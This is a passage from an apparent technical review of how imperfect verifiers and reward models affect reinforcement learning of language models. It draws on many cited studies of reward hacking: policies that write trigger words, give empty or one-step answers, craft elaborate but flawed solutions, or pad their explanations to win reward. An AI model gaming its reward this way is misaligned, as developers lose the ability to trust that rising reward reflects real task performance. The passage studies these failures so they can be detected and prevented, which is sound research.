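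Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to reconcile studies that seemed to disagree about how much harm an imperfect verifier does. Suppose that a verifier gives a reward of 1 to accepted answers and 0 to rejected ones, misses a share $m$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $f$ of correct ones. A correct answer then earns $1-f$ on average and a wrong one earns $m$. The difference between them is

$$J=1-f-m.$$

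Training compares several answers to the same prompt, so only $J$ matters, which is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct answers at random, $J$ is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, and the learning signal is three quarters as strong as with a perfect verifier.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If $p$ is the share of wrong answers, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards, then

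$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero, and random reward errors only slow the decline. When $J$ is negative, wrong answers come to predominate. Rad and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping the rewards given to a 3-billion-parameter model that wrote Python programs. Accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

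The equation treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be accepted. In the example where the detector accepts 99% of unfamiliar errors, $J$ falls from 0.71 at the start to 0.12 after one round and −0.03 after two, when the share of correct outputs starts to fall. Rad and colleagues note that $J$ can change during training, and that the equation then gives only the current direction of change. A developer who measured $J$ only before training would have expected the policy to keep improving.

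$J$ also gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight, although one can do more harm than the other. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), missed errors did more harm when the verifier only selected training examples, because accepting a wrong program added a bad example, while rejecting a correct one only removed one of many good examples. Under GRPO, false alarms did more harm, because the policy was penalised for each correct program that the verifier rejected. But according to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues got the opposite result with GRPO. At a $J$ of 0.3, their model scored 16.0 when most mistakes were false alarms and 14.6 when most were missed errors. It is therefore unclear which kind of mistake a developer should try harder to avoid.

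### Which missed errors spread

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic mistakes on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a verifier that knew the right answer and added one flaw at a time. In some runs, for example, it accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The table gives the percentage of new problems that two models solved after training:

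| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Rewarding the words "Certainly" and "python" had very different effects because the words belong to different ways of answering. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began its answer with the word and then mostly solved the problem as usual. It stopped improving once nearly all its answers earned the full reward. A model rewarded for "python" wrote a program, which it had no way to run, and made up the output.

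To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$, meaning a word or phrase that makes the verifier accept an answer:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y).$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger. $A^*(y)$ is the true reward of an answer minus the average for its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are correct more often than average. The team then trained models with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers. These four examples show the pattern:

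| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Without a flaw in the verifier, the true reward reaches about 0.9. Phrases that appear with correct answers spread and keep the true reward below that level. A phrase that appears with wrong answers can ruin the policy if it is common at the start. In one case, the model kept repeating the prompt's "reason step by step" and never answered. If such a phrase is rarer at the start, it tends to disappear.

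Gupta and Joshi summarise this as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows the initial frequency multiplied by the conditional advantage. Egashira and colleagues treat the two as separate factors, and the examples suggest that they were right. The products for the last two phrases are both small negative numbers, −0.008 and −0.017, but one policy was unharmed and the other collapsed. The two phrases with positive products led to outcomes between these extremes.

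The analysis by Rad and colleagues suggests why initial frequency matters. Under GRPO, when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, the one most common at the start grows fastest and eventually crowds out the rest. A trigger that always earns the full reward is treated like another kind of correct answer, so correct answers might crowd out a rare trigger before it could spread. Plain selection would keep the ratio of triggers to correct answers constant.

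A trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" made the verifier accept a wrong answer only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier. At 80%, Qwen's true reward first fell toward zero but began to recover after about 100 steps. Unfamiliar errors behave similarly in the selection example. The detector accepts 80% of them, which is above the average acceptance rate for all outputs in the first round (57.5%) but below it in the second (90%), so they spread and then decline.

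The verifier's error rate before training did not reliably predict the outcome of training. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it missed fewer errors at the start than when it accepted them on both sides. The models still ended up worse, probably because the reward pushed them to overestimate or underestimate. Another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so a verifier flaw involving that word had no effect on it.

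These experiments used one arithmetic task and deliberately simple flaws. Errors that a real verifier misses do not always spread. Gupta and Joshi cite *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), in which wrong programs that passed an incomplete set of tests did not become more common over 800 training steps.

No one seems to have run the same experiment with a detector trained on synthetic errors. There, the error itself could be the trigger. For example, every answer with a dropped carry is wrong, so dropped carries have a negative conditional advantage. If the pattern above holds, a detector that always accepts dropped carries would do little harm to a policy that rarely makes them but could ruin one that often does.

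### Stronger policies make subtler errors

A detector's recall can also fall because the policy becomes more capable. As evidence, Gupta and Joshi cite Zhou and colleagues, who found that Qwen2.5-72B, used as a verifier, rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. Zhou and colleagues did not train either of the models being checked against this verifier, so selection by it can't explain the drop. However, the comparison is between two separate models, not one policy before and after training, and Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect directly during reinforcement learning.

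The comparison is otherwise fairly well controlled. Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the stronger model's errors did not come from a harder set of problems. They also used another language model to look for surface errors, such as contradictions, which became less common as the models got stronger. The verifiers accepted most correct answers from all the models. Since $J$ equals recall minus the false-alarm rate, it was at most 0.68 for the weaker model's answers and at most 0.17 for the stronger one's, so the learning signal would be much weaker for the better policy.

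Rajput and colleagues found a similar trend within one family of models. When GPT-4o-mini judged answers to school arithmetic problems, it missed 12% of the errors made by a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those made by the 14-billion-parameter version. The results for the three largest models, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, were too close to tell apart. Part of the increase may occur because stronger models fail mainly on hard problems. Mistakes in the answer key would also make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors.

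A stronger verifier helps in some cases. On difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini missed 42% of the 7-billion-parameter model's errors, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini missed between 5% and 9%. GPT-4.1 was too strict, however, rejecting 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B for filtering the answers of strong models. A verifier may need to be much stronger than the policy to catch most of its errors, and a fixed verifier loses that advantage as the policy improves.

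### Over-optimisation of reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall in quality before most of this work on verifiers, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and called it over-optimisation. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled pairs of a policy's answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the gold reward.

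The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-n selection, the gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data. The gold reward peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and beyond $d=\alpha/\beta$ the selected answers are worse than the policy's ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$.

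Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold reward to distribution shift, because optimisation leads to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour longer answers goes on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the smaller model's score can't explain the fall. If the score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in the score is real on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the score but keeps rising.

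Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimisation. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the proxy and gold rewards. This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger models make subtler errors, but the experiments compared only two policy sizes and measured general answer quality, not error detection.

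Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with openly available models and found the same rise and fall. They also saw it after reversing a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between people.

The reward models in both studies learned from ordinary answers by the original policy, and Gao and colleagues' labels matched the gold reward exactly. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without synthetic errors or wrong labels. A reward model trained on synthetic errors has an extra disadvantage, because the policy's errors differ from the synthetic ones even before optimisation begins.

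More data lets a developer optimise further, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that the average improvement $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of labelled comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. Doubling the number of comparisons increases the useful amount of KL divergence by at most 0.69.

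They tested the prediction with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold reward, but $\log M$ alone explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. All the training comparisons used a policy's natural answers. Extra examples from an error injector might help even less, because they would mostly repeat errors that the detector already catches.

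## What happened when policies were trained against imperfect detectors

Egashira and colleagues deliberately built simple flaws into their verifiers. Other teams have trained policies against working reward models, whose flaws were unintended, and tracked the policies' true performance during training. Rewards often rose while true performance stalled or fell. However, few of these reward models had been trained on synthetic errors, so the runs are good evidence that policies exploit a reward model's blind spots, but not that synthetic training data caused those blind spots.

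### Elaborate mistakes and empty answers

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models from two public families, Skywork and Qwen. Neither appears to have learned from injected errors. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) lists both among models whose step labels came from people or from known final answers.

Before any policy training, GPT-4o altered thousands of solutions from ProcessBench. Some of the changes affected only the style, while others made the solution wrong for the problem or removed the problem altogether. The table gives the average change in the score of each family's 7-billion-parameter model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

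| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded, lengthened, shortened or reordered | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Numbers in the problem changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Problem replaced with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Problem removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models correctly ignored style, but they detected the corruptions unevenly. Qwen's model lowered its score by 0.85 when the numbers in the problem no longer matched the solution, but by only 0.32 when the solution belonged to a different problem. This fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that reward models mainly check for consistency. It is less certain which model misses which corruption, because Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork's model as much better at detecting an unrelated problem, but their own averages suggest the opposite.

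Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest, with a reward model's score as the only reward. With Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the policy never solved more than 3% to 4% of the problems. With Qwen's reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

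The two policies exploited their reward models in different ways. The one trained against Skywork's model wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning. The one trained against Qwen's model wrote "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and stopped. Qwen's model is built to find the first wrong step, so the team used the lowest step score as the score of the whole solution. The policy's one sentence contained no mathematics, so it had no wrong step to lower that score.

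The team tested how much of the Skywork gain came from style by having the trained policy solve AIME 2025 problems and then rewording its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because a reworded solution can keep its impressive structure.

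Rewording the ProcessBench solutions had lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.02 on average. A reward model can thus seem insensitive to style on ordinary solutions and still give higher scores to the style that a policy develops in training. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier test used the larger Skywork model.

A direct search for text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions worked very well against Skywork's small model but failed against Qwen's. In training, a policy still got full marks from Qwen's model within 100 steps, so a developer who had relied on the search would have thought the model safe when it wasn't.

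These runs are weak evidence of how much damage a reward model can do, because the policy could solve almost none of the problems before training. It had little accuracy to lose and few correct solutions to learn from. Tiwari and colleagues report no comparison run that rewarded correct answers, so we can't tell how much a perfect reward would have helped.

### Rewards for correct but unfinished work

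Qwen's model correctly found no mistake in the policy's one-line answer. The same problem appeared when Gadetsky and colleagues compared two process reward models built from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Both learned from the solutions in PRM800K, whose errors are natural. The supervised model also received the human labels, while the unsupervised one received no labels.

The unsupervised model learned from the language model's own judgments. Suppose that the first error in a solution might be at step $j$. The language model reads the solution with a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after step $j$. The guess then gets the score

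$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+,$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities that the language model gives to a plus or a minus after step $t$. If no step is wrong, every step gets a plus and the first term disappears. The language model scored about thirteen solutions in a row, so its marks on earlier solutions could inform its judgment of later ones. The reward model was trained to choose error positions with high scores.

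The unsupervised model showed no meaningful advantage in tests on fixed solutions. It averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the smaller model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K's human labels. When each reward model chose the best of eight answers, the unsupervised model's choices were right 60.1% of the time and the supervised model's 60.0%.

Reinforcement learning separated them clearly. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three policies on the harder problems in MATH, for up to 532 iterations and with three random seeds each. The table shows when the policies began to exploit each reward model:

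| Policy | Supervised reward model | Unsupervised reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Around iteration 30 | Around iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before iteration 50 | Never |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | After several hundred iterations | Never |

Policies trained against the supervised model ended up writing empty or nearly empty answers, which earned a reward of about 0.65. Qwen2.5-7B, trained against the unsupervised model, learned to write one correct step and stop. For example, when asked for the values of $n$ that satisfy $|2n-7|=3$, it wrote that either $2n-7=3$ or $2n-7=-3$ and earned a reward of 0.99 without solving either equation.

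The training method helps to explain both habits. It rewarded a solution roughly according to its worst step, so each additional step was a chance to lose reward. The reward also had to depend on whether the policy reached an answer, because catching more wrong steps would not have stopped the policy from writing one correct step and leaving the problem unsolved.

Checking the final answer on a tenth of the training problems did not stop any of the three policies from exploiting the supervised model. In one run, the smallest policy began exploiting it sooner than it did without the check.

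Even the supervised reward model was useful for a while. The last checkpoint of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saved before the collapse averaged 45.8% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.2% for a policy trained only on whether its final answers were right. The policy trained with the unsupervised reward model reached 47.3%. It was easy to stop training in time here because a sudden drop in answer length made the problem visible. Elaborate but flawed solutions would be harder to notice.

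### A task with an exactly computable reward

In mathematics, a final answer is easy to check but the reasoning behind it is not. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can grade the reasons too. The task concerns access rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email. Each case has ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains passwords. A program can check all 124,416 possible cases.

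The policy receives a case, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. Another program lists the features that the explanation cites. The team grades these features using minimal sufficient reasons. A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision whatever values the other features have, and minimal if dropping any feature would make the set insufficient.

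Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall is the largest share of any one such reason that the explanation covers. The true reward is the $F_1$ of the two, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. It measures how faithful the explanation is to the actual grounds for the decision.

One explanation from late in training said that the rules had blocked an email and cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its true reward was

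$$\frac{2\times 0.375\times 1}{0.375+1}\approx 0.55.$$

A verifier that checked only whether the cited features were sufficient gave it the maximum score, because the eight features included the three that determined the decision.

This sufficiency check was one of seven flawed verifiers that the team compared with the exact one. Six were programs with a deliberate flaw, and the seventh was a prompted language model that decided which features an explanation cited. None had been trained on synthetic errors.

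Synthetic errors did have a role in testing the verifiers. For 60 cases, the team wrote six kinds of probe text from templates. One kind gave a correct minimal reason. The others gave half of one, cited every feature, cited none, stated the wrong decision or cited only irrelevant features. The exact reward of every probe is known, which yields two measurements that need no policy:

- **Selection error** is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two probes, with a tie counting as half an error.
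- **The signed gap** is the verifier's score minus the true reward, averaged over the probes. A verifier is optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 150 steps against each verifier. Its true reward on new sets of rules was 0.731 at the start. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two runs:

| Verifier | Flaw | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward after training |
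|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
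| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model | May misread which features are cited | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on new sets of rules while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations became shorter even as they cited more features, so a developer who watched only for growing length would have missed the padding.

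Training against the exact verifier raised the true reward to an average of 0.871, which is 0.218 higher than the average for the sufficiency runs. Arunkumar and colleagues call this difference the damage. Nearly two thirds of it is improvement that the sufficiency runs failed to make, and the rest is a decline in their true reward.

The policy trained on recall alone also padded its explanations. When the reward depended only on the stated decision, almost every explanation stated it correctly and earned full marks, so the policy had no differences in reward to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. Noise weakened the training but didn't lead to any particular trick, and the last three verifiers in the table did little or no harm.

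### Predicting the kind of failure

The two probe measurements largely distinguish these outcomes. The verifiers that led to padding were optimistic and often ranked probes wrongly. The noisy verifier made about as many ranking mistakes but was pessimistic, and the harmless verifiers made few. To predict the outcome-only failure, a developer also needs a short trial run to see how often all answers get the same reward.

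Arunkumar and colleagues predicted padding in writing before the sufficiency runs, but did not timestamp the prediction. They informally expected the policy to exploit the language model too, because it scored the starting policy's explanations at 0.884 when their true reward was 0.731. But the language model ranked the probes well, and training against it did no measurable harm.

The probe figures in the table come from a second round of probes, which the team ran after these training runs. A first round, done before training on a single set of rules, gave broadly similar figures for the verifiers it covered. For a stricter test of prediction, the team registered its predictions in advance and then did a new series of runs with different software. Those runs again produced padding, lost learning signals, dilution and harmless flaws.

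The amount of damage was much less predictable. For the original runs, the team fitted the formula

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps on which the answers' rewards differed. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the sufficiency verifier in the first new series, the formula predicted damage of 0.311, but the measured damage was 0.084. Across ten new comparisons, it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, always positive but never half as large as the original 0.218.

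The team varied the number of trainable parameters, the numerical precision and the amount of training, but could not explain the difference. According to *SimHack* (2026), the same starting policy can exploit a reward very differently under different training settings, so damage measured in one setup may not apply to another.

The damage also depended on how capable the starting policy was. With Phi-3.5-mini, a smaller model, the damage was too small to distinguish from zero. When the model had more preparation on the task before reinforcement learning, the damage rose to 0.087. A flaw that seems harmless with a weak policy may matter once the policy improves. However, further gains in ability did not steadily increase the damage.

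It is less clear whether optimistic verifiers are worse than pessimistic ones. In the original runs, the noisy verifier in the table did about as much damage as the sufficiency verifier, with about the same selection error. The slope is steeper for optimistic verifiers because their runs had fewer steps with any learning signal, so each of those steps appears to have done more harm. The new runs are better evidence of a difference. In two of them, the same amount of noise caused damage of 0.018 and 0.012, compared with 0.083 and 0.093 for the sufficiency verifier.

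True reward can fall even when the verifier has no flaw for the policy to exploit. Under an earlier training recipe, which did not limit the size of updates, one policy trained against an exact verifier collapsed to a true reward of 0.401. That result comes from only eight test cases, but the fall is too large to blame on the small sample.

The exact reward is not a perfect objective either. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padding policy on real access rules that it had not been trained on. It cited nearly everything relevant, with a recall of 0.965, but its precision was only 0.702. Its $F_1$ of 0.779 was still the highest of the six policies tested, though the differences were within the margin of error. A developer who looked only at $F_1$ would not have noticed the padding.

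Policies did not exploit every flaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs with biases planted in a judge that graded answers against written criteria. Policies learned to exploit a bias towards particular wording and another towards self-praise. In two other settings they did not, perhaps because they rarely produced the behaviour the judge favoured. This would match Egashira and colleagues' finding that a trigger's initial frequency affects whether it spreads.

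### Runs that changed the training data

No published study seems to have trained the same policy against two versions of a reward model, one trained on synthetic errors and the other on natural ones. Three experiments changed part of a detector's training data and then optimised against that detector.

To find out why policies exploited their supervised and unsupervised models in different ways, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third model on the same solutions by the ordinary supervised method, but with labels from the unsupervised model. With this third model, Qwen2.5-7B no longer learned to write empty answers. Instead, it put a whole solution into one very long step, which again avoided the risk of adding more steps. The form of the exploit therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method. Different training errors might have a similar effect, but this experiment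 did not vary them.

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, added synthetic errors to the training data of a detector, COMET, which scores a translation by comparing it with the source sentence and a reference translation. COMET had learned from human ratings of real systems' output. The researchers sampled 100 translations of each sentence, had COMET score each one using the others as references, and kept the one with the highest average score. This procedure selected among the translation system's outputs without changing the system.

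Choosing translations with COMET exposed the metric's weakness with numbers and names. One chosen translation gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left his band. In translations chosen with COMET, 7.2% of the numbers were wrong, compared with 4.4% and 4.6% for two older metrics that count matching words or letters.

An earlier test with synthetic errors had suggested that COMET could handle numbers, because it mostly scored a correct translation higher than a copy with a number swapped. But real candidates differ in many ways at once, and COMET gave number errors too little weight. In translations from German to English, changing one digit lowered the score by 0.024 on average, while changing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270. A translation with a wrong year could easily outscore a correct one if its wording was slightly better.

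Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on its original 640,000 examples plus about 61,000 with damaged numbers or names, which got lower scores. They then repeated the selection. The table shows how well numbers matched the source and names matched the reference, as $F_1$ scores:

| Source of translations | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
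|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translators | 93.2 | 93.5 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Chosen by original COMET | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Chosen by retrained COMET | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

Human translations score below 100 because the automatic comparison counts some harmless differences as errors, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". Retraining closed about four fifths of the gap to human translators for numbers in German–English translation, and between 14% and 27% of the gap in the other three columns. Adding more synthetic examples did not help.

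Training on synthetic errors made COMET somewhat harder to exploit and barely changed its agreement with human ratings. But the gains were mostly small, even though the researchers chose the errors to target a weakness they already knew about. They suspect that the language model underlying COMET represents different numbers similarly, which would be hard to undo with extra training.

The closest experiment with reinforcement learning is in *Cooper*, by Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025). Their reward model compares a solution to a math problem with a reference answer. They trained it on about 58,700 solutions from eleven language models, so the errors in its training data were natural. Its accuracy was 89.4% on a benchmark of such comparisons.

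As in the earlier experiments on over-optimisation, training the reward model on natural outputs did not stop policies from exploiting it. When Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained against the fixed reward model, the reward rose to nearly 1.0, but average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 54.9% to 38.9%. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 38.5% to 24.8%.

Hong and colleagues then kept updating the reward model while the policy trained. At each step, a rule-based program picked a correct solution by the current policy, and a language model rewrote it to reach a wrong answer. If the program did not reject that answer, the language model tried again. The reward model learned to score the original above the rewritten version, using the Bradley-Terry loss. With these updates, the collapse disappeared, and the two policies reached 58.0% and 42.7%.

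The team could have used the policy's own wrong answers, but the program did not identify them reliably enough. In a test, 28% of the answers it rejected were correct, and it had rejected most of these because it could not read their format. Rewriting a correct solution avoided this problem.

This is the best evidence so far that synthetic errors can help a reward model withstand optimisation, but the errors themselves may not have made the difference. The updates also kept supplying the reward model with the policy's latest correct solutions, and a reward model that keeps changing may be harder to exploit regardless of what it learns. The reward model's benchmark accuracy stayed at about 89.7% throughout, so the updates did not make it noticeably better at judging ordinary solutions.

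The practical gain was also small. Policies trained only on the rule-based program's verdicts reached 57.5% and 42.2%, half a point less than policies trained with the updated reward model. Two further runs would show what the synthetic errors contributed. One would update the reward model on the policy's own wrong answers, with reliable labels. The other would train it on the same damaged solutions before policy training and then leave it fixed.

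## What a test must contain to predict performance in training

Hong and colleagues' reward model scored 89.4% on a benchmark, yet a policy trained against it lost 16 points of accuracy. Developers mostly judge reward models by such scores, because a fixed set of labelled answers costs far less than a training run. How well the score predicts the result of training depends on which answers the benchmark contains and on properties of the reward model that accuracy does not measure.

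### Accuracy and the policy's results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B on the same preference data, after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each of the ten in turn played the part of the true reward, with the other nine as imperfect copies of it. The team then optimised a policy against each reward model, once by best-of-n selection and once by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. They measured the result as

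$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)},$$

where $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised against the imperfect reward model and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised against the true one. A value of 0.5 means that the policy made half of the possible improvement.

The Spearman correlation between this ratio and accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

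Wen and colleagues found no clear gain from building the test out of the policy's own answers. When they sampled answers from Llama-3-8B, the model they were optimising, the correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n selection and rose to 0.65 for PPO, a rise within the margin of error. The quality of the answers in each pair mattered more. The best tests for PPO compared very good answers with middling ones, while the best tests for best-of-n selection compared middling answers with poor ones. PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model ends up comparing mostly good answers. This is a reason to include answers from late in training, which the starting policy rarely produces.

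The experiment is less informative about synthetic errors, because randomly reversed labels make a reward model noisy without hiding any particular kind of error from it. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed as in the earlier discussion of over-optimisation, the accuracy $A$ determines what share $s$ of any rise in the score is real:

$$s=\sin^2\!\big(\pi(A-\tfrac12)\big).$$

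(Here $\pi$ is the number, not the policy.) About 10% of the rise is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%. Under these assumptions, a developer would need to know only the accuracy.

The results did not fit this formula well, even with random label noise. For some pairs of reward models, the true reward hardly fell as selection became stronger, while for others with similar accuracy it clearly fell. A detector that always misses one kind of error, such as dropped carries, would probably fit even worse.

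### The spread of the scores

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be a slow teacher if its scores are nearly equal. Razin and colleagues measured the spread by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

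The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a proven lower limit proportional to the variance of the reward to the power of $-1/3$. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this limit is ten times higher.

For a detector that only accepts or rejects, the variance is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of outputs it accepts. On a synthetic test with equal numbers of damaged and intact outputs, a good detector accepts about half, so the variance is close to its maximum of 0.25. If the same detector misses most of a policy's natural errors and accepts 99% of its outputs, the variance is only 0.01. The synthetic test would then overstate both the detector's recall and the strength of its learning signal.

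To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. The training pairs came partly from the policy itself and partly from UltraFeedback, a public collection of other models' answers. A stronger reward model supplied the true reward. The team made a sixth reward model by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order:

| Share of training prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
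|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| None, compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Testing the five trained reward models on UltraFeedback ranks them in almost the opposite order from testing them on the policy's answers. Policies trained with the models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's answers learned poorly and tended to hack the reward. All of these answers were natural, so a test can mislead even without synthetic errors if its answers come from models other than the policy.

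Across the six reward models, the rise in true reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The sixth model, which combines perfect accuracy with deliberately low variance, helps explain the negative correlation. The other five rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy, so comparing them can't show which matters more. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

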